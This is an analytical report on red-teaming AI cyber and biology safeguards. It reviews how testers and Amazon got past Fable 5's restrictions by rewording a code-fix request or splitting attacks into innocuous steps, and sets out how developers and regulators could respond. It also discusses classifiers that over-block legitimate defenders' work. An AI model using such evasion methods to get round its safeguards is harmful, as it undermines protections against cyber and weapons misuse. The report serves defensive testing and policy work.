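Anthropic built most of its testing around offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or a worm, and compromising a target system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards, not a lack of ability. In the table, "stand-in" means Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

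| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Launch version of the safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bounty | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts, or 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
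| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | Five days adapting an old attack, then about five on Boundary Point Jailbreaking | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours | No progress on ransomware |
| ALICE | Stand-in | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
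| Unnamed partner | Launch version of the safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |

The partner tried jailbreaks that were already public, while the institute developed its own, which may explain why the last row seems to conflict with the first. Together, the two results suggest that the safeguards stopped people who copied old methods and slowed experts without stopping them.

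Anthropic acknowledges the bounties' weaknesses. Unlike real attackers, participants couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, and they couldn't run highly automated attacks because they had no programming interface. The private bounty was short, and Anthropic's checks on who could join kept the number of attempts low. The public one had far more attempts but used the stand-in, whose first-stage detector Anthropic had trained on a different model's internal activity. The automated attacker partly makes up for these limits, since it could rewind and was tested against Fable 5 itself. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, so its 5% against Fable 5 isn't simply the result of a weak attacker.

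The institute cautioned that it had a compressed testing window and had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model uses tools. It asked readers not to treat the time it took as a measure of how Fable 5 compares with other models. It was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model.

#### Could these tests have found Amazon's method?

Most of the testers could not have found this jailbreak before release, because their tasks required an attack. A bounty hunter who got Fable 5 to patch a file would have won nothing and had no reason to report it. Two testers, ALICE and the institute, came close. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked some borderline requests and let similar ones through, which fits a model that refuses to review code and then agrees to fix it. The institute got answers to single questions in areas that included vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

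So Anthropic knew before launch that its safeguards were unreliable at this boundary, and said so publicly. The most likely cause of the break is that testers found this kind of weakness and Anthropic accepted it. But Anthropic doesn't describe ALICE's borderline requests, so they may not have included anything like Amazon's.

### The case for the order and the case against it

The administration's best argument rests on what the model behind the safeguards can do. The AI Security Institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, and the model completed a simulated attack of this kind in six out of ten attempts. If three words were enough to get round one restriction, officials had reason to ask whether the others were as easy to bypass. They don't seem to have acted on Amazon's word alone. iClarified (2026) reports, secondhand,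 that security researchers tested the findings before the president approved the order, and according to Axios at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June.

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. This would be persuasive if Amazon had reached the capabilities that make Mythos dangerous, but nothing published so far shows that it did. A source familiar with the government's thinking made a more modest criticism, telling Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. This criticism has some merit, because a company that has just released its most dangerous model to the public should expect people to want more than an assurance that the first reported jailbreak is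 minor.

Moussouris argues that there was no bypass, because defenders need a model that finds flaws, fixes them and tests the fixes. Anthropic picked her as a reviewer, so she was not a neutral choice, but she told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison quotes, that the company isn't paying her. She also serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Her account of what the researchers did is specific enough for Amazon to correct if it's wrong. Her conclusion goes slightly too far. Fable 5 refused to review the code and then did much the same work when someone reworded the request, so a restriction did fail, even if the model would have been better without it.

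Other security executives sided with her in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Kahn counted about 100 signatures on 15 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 a day later. The signers argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could review code in a similar way, and that Fable 5's protections were so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day.

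The letter is good evidence of what defenders need from these models, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. The signers also wrote that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding flaws or weaponising exploits. Anthropic's results support the claim about finding flaws but not the one about weaponising exploits, given the tenfold gap on Firefox.

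Anthropic's main objection was that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Nearly all other models do have narrow jailbreaks, which supports the objection. But an objection to the general rule doesn't show whether this jailbreak was harmless, which depends on the comparison with weaker models.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

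The 99% applies to the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it, and a request to improve code can be worded in many ways. Even where the fix works, it may do little for security if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing. When the classifier blocks a request to fix a file, the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older model that by Anthropic's own account can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration.

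Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would only make the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the fix did so, since most of defenders' work is routine coding and debugging. Anthropic concedes that there are extra false alarms but hasn't said how many, so it's hard to tell whether they are a nuisance or a serious loss.

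The Commerce Department's own experts may have thought highly of the original safeguards, even though the department had treated them as a national security problem. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the department's centre for evaluating AI models, tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic gave no figures, and it made the claim in the post announcing Fable 5's return to the market. In a statement quoted by the Miami Herald, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

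### Fable 5.1 and the change of policy

Less than three months after the order, Anthropic decided to allow much of what Amazon had found. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 explains that any user may ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. Defenders normally have the source code of the software they maintain and attackers often don't, so a request to search a compiled program is more often a sign of an attack.

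The change affects what testers count as a break. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic ruled that one consisted of finding and patching a vulnerability, which the new policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a weaker second model. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan also got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them, which Anthropic also permits.

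Fable 5.1's record would look worse under the rules Anthropic applied in June, but the change in rules was not deceptive. Security professionals had asked for it, Anthropic announced it openly, and it matches what the company had always argued about finding flaws. Anyone comparing the two models' jailbreak counts should still check which policy each count was based on. The change also doesn't settle whether Fable 5's safeguards failed in June, because Anthropic intended them to block some of these requests at the time.

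Anthropic adds that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for either model, but this does not rule out serious ones in the lower severity bands.

### How far the break should change opinions

Amazon's method took very little effort, which normally counts heavily against the testing. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy called Bessent, and programmers routinely ask models to fix code. Thousands of people had probably made the same request by then without thinking of it as a jailbreak. But rival models gave the same help without a trick, so the method's ease is weak evidence against Anthropic's testing. The method was also narrow, and as far as anyone has shown, it unlocked mostly harmless help.

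Suppose that a jailbreak like this has a 0.90 probability of appearing within days of launch if the testing was adequate and 0.97 if it wasn't. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, so a reader who was 70% confident in the testing should now be 68% confident.

The administration would dispute those inputs. If the demonstration exploit was a real attack that weaker models couldn't have written, the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.60, for a ratio of 3, and the 70% would fall to 44%. Almost the whole disagreement is therefore about what one script contains and whether Haiku 4.5 can reproduce it. A neutral laboratory with a copy of Amazon's report could probably check this in a day.

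### Was the testing adequate?

If red teaming has to find and remove every flaw, Anthropic's failed, as everyone else's does.

Anthropic did well compared with its peers. It gave a government institute the final version of the safeguards, whereas OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without a working check of its final version by the same institute. Anthropic also used several kinds of tester and published results that made its product look bad. The main doubt is about the amount of human work. In its June statement, Anthropic claimed thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff. That total may be correct, but readers can't check it. The system card accounts for about 1,000 hours in the public bounty and perhaps a few weeks of work by contractors and the institute. It gives no hours for Anthropic's own staff, and its section on attacks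 against the cyber safeguards names no US government tester.

Anthropic comes off worst in its public claims. Nothing in June contradicted its expectation that the classifiers would hold up for several days, if that refers to universal jailbreaks, though the public had less than four days to try. In a passage quoted by SC Media, it also called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult" without defining "breaking". That was unwise, since a reader could fairly feel misled on learning that three ordinary words got past one of the restrictions. On 12 June it announced that its tests had shown the safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any previously released model. The automated attacker's results support this only for Anthropic's own models. The unnamed partner ranked Fable 5 first among the models it tested, but the only others Anthropic names are two of its own,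 and the institute had specifically warned against such comparisons. The claim could still be true, but the published tests don't establish it.

The decision to release the model was probably sound. The weakness Amazon found was of a kind Anthropic already knew about, and on the available evidence it gave attackers very little. Anthropic took a bigger gamble by launching while the AI Security Institute was still working on an attack that had already got the model through some steps of longer operations, given that the underlying model turns most Firefox crashes into working exploits. Anthropic was relying on its monitoring and on its promise to patch quickly if the institute or anyone else succeeded. The plan is defensible, but the launch would have been easier to defend if Anthropic had waited for the institute to finish.

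Overall, the testing was adequate for the release and for Anthropic's more careful claims, but not for its boldest claim. This conclusion depends little on the June jailbreak. A careful reader could have reached nearly all of it from the system card on launch day.

Three missing facts could change this conclusion. The most important is what the institute achieved after launch. If it completed long attacks within another day or two, Anthropic released the model too early, regardless of what Amazon found. The second is the full text of Amazon's report, including the demonstration exploit and the results for other models. The third is whether a China-linked group used the method, and for what. If it did, and got help that neither GPT-5.5 nor Kimi could have given, then Anthropic was wrong about the capability gain, and both its monitoring and its decision to accept the weakness would look much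 worse.

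## What the developer should do after a break

A developer that hears of a break has to stop people from using it, then find out why its own testing didn't prevent it. In an imaginary example, a graduate student found a universal biology jailbreak in Marlow's model Tern 2 after three biologists with no jailbreaking experience had spent 60 hours looking for one and found nothing.

### Reproducing and grading the report

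Marlow's staff start by running the student's method on the released product, using questions the student didn't choose and enough attempts to measure how often it works. If they try the prompt twice, get two refusals and close the report, they could miss a method that works only some of the time, and the student could then post a video of it working.

Next, the developer should grade the jailbreak's severity, because that determines how quickly it has to do everything else. When outside testers report an attack to OpenAI, the company first checks whether the attack produces forbidden answers on several examples, then tries it on long hacking tasks, which the company most wants to block. Anthropic plans to use its draft severity scale to decide how fast to respond, and promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

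A grader can underrate a jailbreak by rating only the answers in the report instead of everything the method can get the model to answer. A responsible student might demonstrate the method on a mild question, and a hurried grader would then call the jailbreak mild. A second grader who hasn't seen the first score can catch this by trying the method on all 20 of Marlow's test tasks.

### Searching the logs for earlier use

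Marlow also needs to know whether anyone used the method before the student did. Searching for the student's exact wording will miss everyone who phrased it differently, so an empty result could mean only that the search was too narrow. Staff can test the search by running reworded versions of the attack from ordinary accounts. If the search finds only half of those sessions, Marlow can't claim that nobody misused the method.

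Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a similar check. The report covers the protections for models that might help someone with basic scientific training obtain or make a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic knows that bounty participants are attacking the classifiers, so it runs its monitoring on their traffic and measures how many successful attacks the monitoring catches.

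Even a good search may not identify the person responsible, since an app with thousands of users can reach the model through a single account. OpenAI lets companies that run such apps label each request with an identifier for the end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

### Limiting the damage

While engineers work on a proper fix, Marlow can block the known wording, make the biology classifier more sensitive, send biology questions to a weaker model or suspend accounts. In the worst case it can withdraw Tern 2.

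A filter for the known wording works only until someone rewords the attack. The developer can tell this has happened when the filter blocks fewer and fewer attempts while the slower monitoring again finds harmful answers.

By contrast, a more sensitive classifier blocks more harmless work. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on new attacks, false alarms on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Overall figures would barely show this increase. If one request in 1,000 concerns advanced biology, it adds less than 0.004 percentage points to the share of all traffic that the developer wrongly blocks. Biologists will notice it, though, so the developer has to measure false alarms on their requests separately.

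Temporary restrictions can also last a long time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Claude Opus 5, and so isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company hopes to solve this with better classifiers and special access for vetted researchers. The June fix for Fable 5's cyber safeguards had a similar drawback for programmers.

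Marlow shouldn't suspend the student's account, even though the student broke its usage policy. Other researchers would hear about the suspension and might post their next jailbreak on social media.

### Fixing the class of attack

A proper fix has to stop the whole family of attacks that the student's method belongs to. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, designed a single classifier in response to two families. In one, attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and in the other they got the model to disguise its answer.

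Anthropic expects to make simple adjustments to its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but allows weeks or months to respond to attacks that need a new kind of defence.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a family of attacks after seeing one example of it. The study covered six families of attack on GPT-4o and two small open models. For each family, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the example, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then trained a guard, a small model that screens requests, on the imitations and on ordinary conversations. Further attacks from the same families succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions of them less than 1/15 as often.

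Most of the improvement depended on the imitations. When the researchers trained the guard on the examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

They also had a language model write text-matching rules to filter out prompts that resembled the example. The rules cut the success of the same attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse on altered ones. A developer that tests such a patch only on the attack it has seen will think it has fixed the problem.

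Anthropic tried the imitation method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. It trained a new classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though Anthropic warns that deploying it can take days.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that looks for prompts unlike those it was trained on and learns from them. Existing guards blocked as few as 12% of attacks that were missing from their training data. The new guard blocked all the test attacks after a median of two updates, half as many as Meta's Llama Guard needed under the same training. It still made mistakes on familiar requests, scoring 85% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

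These results are encouraging, but they come from collections of attacks that people or programs had already written, and nobody in Anthropic's test had a chance to respond to the new classifier. Real attackers do respond. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), an automated attacker that revised its prompts after each failure succeeded 50% of the time against an AI agent with no defence, and still succeeded 39.9% and 35.2% of the time against two defences built to stop jailbreaks. This shows that a developer should measure a fix against people who are trying to get round it. It doesn't show that rapid updating fails, because those defences stayed fixed during the attack.

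Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after the model has given it. The developer may not be able to do so if criminals keep the jailbreak secret. Peng and colleagues caution against relying on rapid fixes where a single answer could cause serious harm, because the jailbreak will already have worked at least once before the developer fixes it.

### Retesting with new people and warning others

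The engineers who wrote the fix are the wrong people to test it, since they will try the variations they had in mind when they wrote it. Relying only on the original testers is also risky. OpenAI prefers firms it has worked with through many launches, because they already understand its safeguards and can build on earlier attacks, but a firm whose usual methods missed one flaw may miss the next in the same way. Marlow should therefore include attackers who haven't worked on Tern 2, give some of them the original method to modify, and let others start from scratch. If those modifying the original method get through within an hour or two, the fix blocks only the specific jailbreak that was found.

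If the method also works on other companies' models, Marlow should warn those companies without waiting for the retest. They can't fix a flaw they haven't heard of, and Marlow's patch may send attackers to their models. Marlow should also tell the relevant authorities about a serious jailbreak for biological weapons. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can have them tested independently.

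The usual failures after a break are hard to see from inside the company. The same method may work on a rival's model months later, or officials may hear of the jailbreak from somebody else. A dated record of who learned what would help, and would have settled the argument over whom Amazon told first about Fable 5.

### Testing the test

Once the jailbreak is under control, Marlow can work out which of the six causes of a break applies, since each calls for a different change. It should read the old test reports first, in case a tester had found the flaw and someone else had decided to accept it.

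| What Marlow finds | What it should change |
|---|---|
| The testers looked for this kind of flaw and missed it | The testers' skills, hours or access |
| The testers found it and Marlow accepted it | The evidence Marlow requires before accepting a risk |
| Marlow wrongly thought it had fixed it | Who checks fixes, and with which variations |
| It was outside the scope | The scope, or the public claims if Marlow leaves the gap |
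| Marlow introduced it after the testing | The rule for releasing safeguards that have changed |
| Nobody knew the method | The collection of attacks used on every product, including old ones |

The testers missed the biology jailbreak even though it was within the scope. Marlow can investigate whether they were unlucky, inexperienced or short of time by repeating the test. It gives the old version of the safeguards, the old instructions and 60 hours each to four new teams who haven't heard about the break. Two teams consist of biologists like the original three, and two include experienced jailbreakers. If all four find the jailbreak, the original team was careless or unlucky. If only the experienced teams do, Marlow chose the wrong people. If nobody does, 60 hours was probably too short. Four teams are too few for a precise answer, but their results are better evidence than the opinions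 of people who already know where the flaw was. Marlow can do this only if it has kept a working copy of the old safeguards.

#### Revising the estimate of effort

Suppose Marlow's safety case assumed that a universal biology jailbreak would take 200 hours to find. The student took 15 hours, but the time spent by the many people who tried and failed also counts. Sharma and colleagues estimated attackers' hours by dividing usage logs into blocks of time and counting the blocks in which each person was active. They set the block length so that the totals matched the hours 69 participants reported. Marlow could use a similar method on its own logs.

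If Marlow finds 600 public hours and adds the testers' 60, the total is 660 hours for one jailbreak. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, one success after 660 hours is consistent with an average of anywhere from about 180 to 26,000 hours per jailbreak. The break alone therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 200-hour figure. Marlow learns more from the repeated test. If both experienced teams succeed within 60 hours, the 200-hour figure was too high, at least for people with experience.

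The safety case also needs an estimate of how often a working jailbreak is publicly available. Anthropic expected in 2025 that highly effective universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be publicly available for no more than one day in every five to ten. If each stays available for ten days, the longest time in Anthropic's range for simple fixes, a new one can appear no more than once every 50 to 100 days for that expectation to hold. A developer that sees them more often has to fix them faster or make them harder to find. When Anthropic learns of a change that could seriously weaken its safety argument, it gives itself 30 days to investigate and take corrective action.

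Marlow should then change the scope of its next test, but not design the whole test around the last break. Adding experienced jailbreakers to the biology team is an obvious improvement. But if Marlow spends its whole budget on variations of the student's method, it will be prepared only for an attack that is already widely known.

### Estimating the flaws that neither team found

Two teams that work separately can give Marlow a rough idea of how much they have both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists tag some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

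Suppose two new teams attack Marlow's repaired classifier. The first finds 12 narrow jailbreaks, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it also found half of all the jailbreaks there are, its 10 are half of the total, and the total is 20. In general,

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common

Together the teams found 16 different jailbreaks, so about 4 remain. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that this simple formula is biased for small samples. A common correction, Chapman's, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives an estimated total of 19.4 here.

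The answer depends heavily on which findings Marlow treats as the same flaw.

| Finds in common | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

Two jailbreaks can look alike but exploit different weaknesses, so reasonable people could disagree about two of these pairs. Depending on how they judged those pairs, the estimate of what remains would range from 1 to 12.

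#### Why shared methods make the estimate too low

The calculation requires that one team's success with a flaw doesn't make the other team's success more likely. Red teams usually fail this condition, because they read the same papers and try the same tricks. Suppose a classifier has 25 flaws that well-known tricks reveal 80% of the time, and 100 flaws that each team has only a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 20 of the easy flaws and 10 of the hard ones. They have 16 easy flaws and 1 hard one in common, so the estimate is

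(30 × 30) / 17 ≈ 53

The true total is 125. The teams have found 43 different flaws, and Marlow would conclude that about 10 remain when there are 82. Both lists contain nearly all the easy flaws, and this large overlap makes the search look almost complete. If the teams divide the work between them, Marlow would instead overestimate how many flaws remain, because the teams will find few of the same ones however thorough they are.

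*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how hard this is to notice. Theodoro used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, and checked the estimates against a complete record. When the logs lost entries independently, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro simulated a fifth more loss for actions that one of the logs couldn't record, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, but was hardly any wider.

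Studies of software inspection found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that software doesn't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture and that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. A developer could make a similar correction by comparing its past estimates with the number of flaws found later. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

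Marlow should treat the estimate from two red teams as a minimum. It should keep testing if the estimate is high, but it shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low.

### Testing that continues after release

Safeguards, products and attackers keep changing, so developers increasingly also test after launch. OpenAI says it will run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 for as long as the model is in use, with further outside assessment and a team to fix problems quickly. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and keeps a bounty open.

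The size of the bounty matters because the same jailbreak may be worth money to criminals. In its 2025 report, Anthropic calculated that its top prize of $26,000 would pay a skilled person $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours, the average time taken by the four people who completed its public demonstration. It also planned to look for signs that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

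There is little public evidence on whether these steps find flaws before attackers do. Developers don't routinely publish how many jailbreaks they learn about after release or how long each takes to fix.

### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

The student's email was useful only because somebody at Marlow read it. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue in an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers that most real developers have no proper way to receive such a report.

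By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI gives an email address instead, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but it received only an automatic reply.

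The two companies that accept reports attach conditions. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers have to apply to a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent. It's unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company that the same method works on its model.

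The developers also grade the reports themselves, using criteria the researcher can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that likes to announce that its model withstood outside testing has a reason to give a jailbreak a lower grade.

Anthropic treats other kinds of flaw differently. It says in its policy for ordinary security flaws that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose them publicly. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use the channel without signing an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, but it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference, since biological weapons are hardly a lesser risk.

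They may slightly overstate how closed the weapons channels are. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced that the company was also accepting reports of universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats. Gleave also has an interest in this, because FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments. But the companies' own terms confirm the main complaint about confidentiality.

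#### The developers' reasons

If a researcher publishes a biology jailbreak before the developer fixes it, anyone can use it, and the answers it produced may be dangerous even after the fix. These risks justify keeping the prompts and answers confidential, but not forbidding the researcher to say, a year later, that the jailbreak existed and that the developer took four months to fix it.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to use the reporting tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither had a place to describe a method or guaranteed any action.

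One reply to Google is that developers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks from a few examples, and Peng and colleagues' results support this. But Google is right that some jailbreaks take a long time to fix, since Anthropic also allows months for the hardest ones. A slow fix is still a poor reason to refuse a report, because a developer that knows about a jailbreak can restrict access or watch for its use in the meantime.

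Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also leave reports unanswered for fear of lawsuits, but they don't show that any developer has ignored a report for this reason. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's own records of its models' risks might later help someone sue it for negligence.

#### The clearinghouse proposal

Each developer can adopt some of the remedies on its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover harmful answers and full prompts, but to let researchers tell governments and other affected developers straight away, and describe their work publicly in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert, keep reporting channels open all year, and regularly share jailbreak data with each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google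 DeepMind have already agreed to share such data through the Frontier Model Forum.

One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would check researchers' identities, take their reports and grade them on a common scale with help from specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The developers would fund the researchers' rewards. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

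The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of flaws in ordinary software since 1988, is the model for handling reports of AI flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends these reports into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which thieves and foreign intelligence services would want. Telling five companies about a flaw also creates more chances for a leak than telling one. These risks are reasons to secure the clearinghouse well and fix flaws quickly. Jailbreaks also leak under the present arrangement, because researchers who dislike the terms publish them on social media.

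### A model public statement

After a break, a developer should tell the public what it had tested, why the flaw remained at release and what has changed. In its June post about Fable 5, Anthropic described the jailbreak, the fix and the fix's drawbacks for harmless users, but didn't say whether testers had already seen this kind of weakness. Marlow's statement could read as follows.

> On 4 May, a graduate student showed us a way to get Tern 2 to answer forbidden questions about biological weapons. We reproduced it the next day, and it worked on 17 of our 20 test questions and on every version we have released. Before launch, three biologists with no jailbreaking experience spent 60 hours looking for jailbreaks like this, in English, and found none. We have since given the same task to four new teams who didn't know about the report, and only the two with jailbreaking experience found the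 flaw. The original testers did what we asked, but we chose the wrong mix of people. We blocked the reported wording on 5 May and released a retrained classifier on 12 May. Two outside teams then attacked it for 400 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but they did find 16 narrow ones, which we have fixed. At least four more probably exist, and nobody has yet tested the latest fixes as thoroughly. The new classifier wrongly blocks 22% of the harmless questions in our advanced biology test, up from 15%, and we are working to reduce this. In our logs, we found two other accounts using a similar method and reported both to the authorities. In a trial, our search found 45 of 50 sessions that we had planted, so it may have missed some real ones. The method also worked on two other companies' models, and we told both companies on 6 May. The student is free to publish a general account from 1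 August. From now on, every team that tests for a serious harm will include experienced jailbreakers. We had estimated that a jailbreak like this would take 200 hours to find, which was too high, and we have withdrawn the estimate until we have better evidence.

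## What regulators should do after a break

A regulator usually hears of a break before anyone has written a statement like Marlow's. It may have only a screenshot, a phone call from a rival company and the developer's insistence that the problem is minor. It then has to decide whether to limit the model at once, whether to investigate the testing, and whether to punish the developer. If it treats these as one decision, it may end up using an emergency order as a punishment.

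### Three decisions and the evidence for each

| Decision | What it depends on | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency limit | How much harm the limit would prevent before a fix arrives | The method works on the current product and gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere |
| Inquiry | Whether there is a real chance that the testing was inadequate | The break was within the tested scope, used an old or cheap method, or contradicts a public claim |
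| Penalty | Whether the developer broke a duty it already had | Records that show the breach |

An emergency limit responds to the danger a jailbreak poses, whether or not the developer was at fault. If a universal jailbreak that gets the model to help make nerve agents is circulating, it is equally dangerous whether the developer tested for 60 hours or 6,000. Officials could ask the developer to block one subject, or to restrict the model to vetted customers for a week, instead of withdrawing it.

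Regulators can open an inquiry on much weaker evidence, because a mistaken one does little harm. If officials read Marlow's test reports and find good work, Marlow has lost a few days of staff time. The most useful records are the testers' pre-launch reports, the history of changes to the safeguards, and the notes on who accepted which risk. Together they should show which of the six causes of a break applies.

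A break alone rarely justifies a penalty. Even after the severe break in the earlier calculation, there was a 19% chance that the testing was adequate. The 81% chance that it was inadequate is enough to justify an inquiry, but a regulator that fined every developer at that level would punish about one in five for bad luck, when an inquiry could have shown which developers had tested adequately. Inadequate testing also isn't always illegal. A break alone can justify a penalty when it is itself a breach, for example because the developer had promised a customer in a contract that no public jailbreak would work.

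### Should any jailbreak be enough to withdraw a model?

Anthropic objected that the June order, applied as a general rule, would stop nearly all releases. Arithmetic supports this. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8, and if each had led to a 19-day suspension, one after another, the model would have been unavailable for nearly five years. Meanwhile, its users would have moved to other models that can also be jailbroken.

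The argument on the other side concerns harms that nobody can undo. A regulator that waits for proof that a jailbreak has helped someone make a biological weapon is waiting for the weapon. If the harm is bad enough, officials should act on a fairly small probability of it. Roughly, a limit is worth imposing if

reduction in the chance of harm × damage > cost of the limit

Suppose a chemical attack would do $10 billion of damage, and suspending a model for ten days would cost its developer and users $200 million. The suspension is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than 2 percentage points. If blocking only chemistry questions would cost $5 million, the reduction needs to exceed only 0.05 points. Officials can justify the narrow limit with a reduction one-fortieth as large, which is a good reason to try it first.

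The formula uses the reduction in the chance of harm, and this is easy to forget in an emergency. If attackers can get the same help from three other models, suspending one of them prevents almost nothing, however alarming its answers are. (If all four give serious help with weapons, officials should act on all four.)

The formula is of little use for the very worst harms, because nobody can estimate the tiny probabilities involved. With damage of $10 trillion, even the full suspension is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of harm by 0.002 percentage points. Agreeing on a rule in advance would be better. For example, a confirmed universal jailbreak for biological weapons, in a model known to help novices substantially, could trigger an immediate block on advanced biology questions until outside testers try and fail to jailbreak the model again.

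The risk of irreversible harm gives regulators good reason to act before harm is proven, but it is a poor reason to act on every demonstrated jailbreak.

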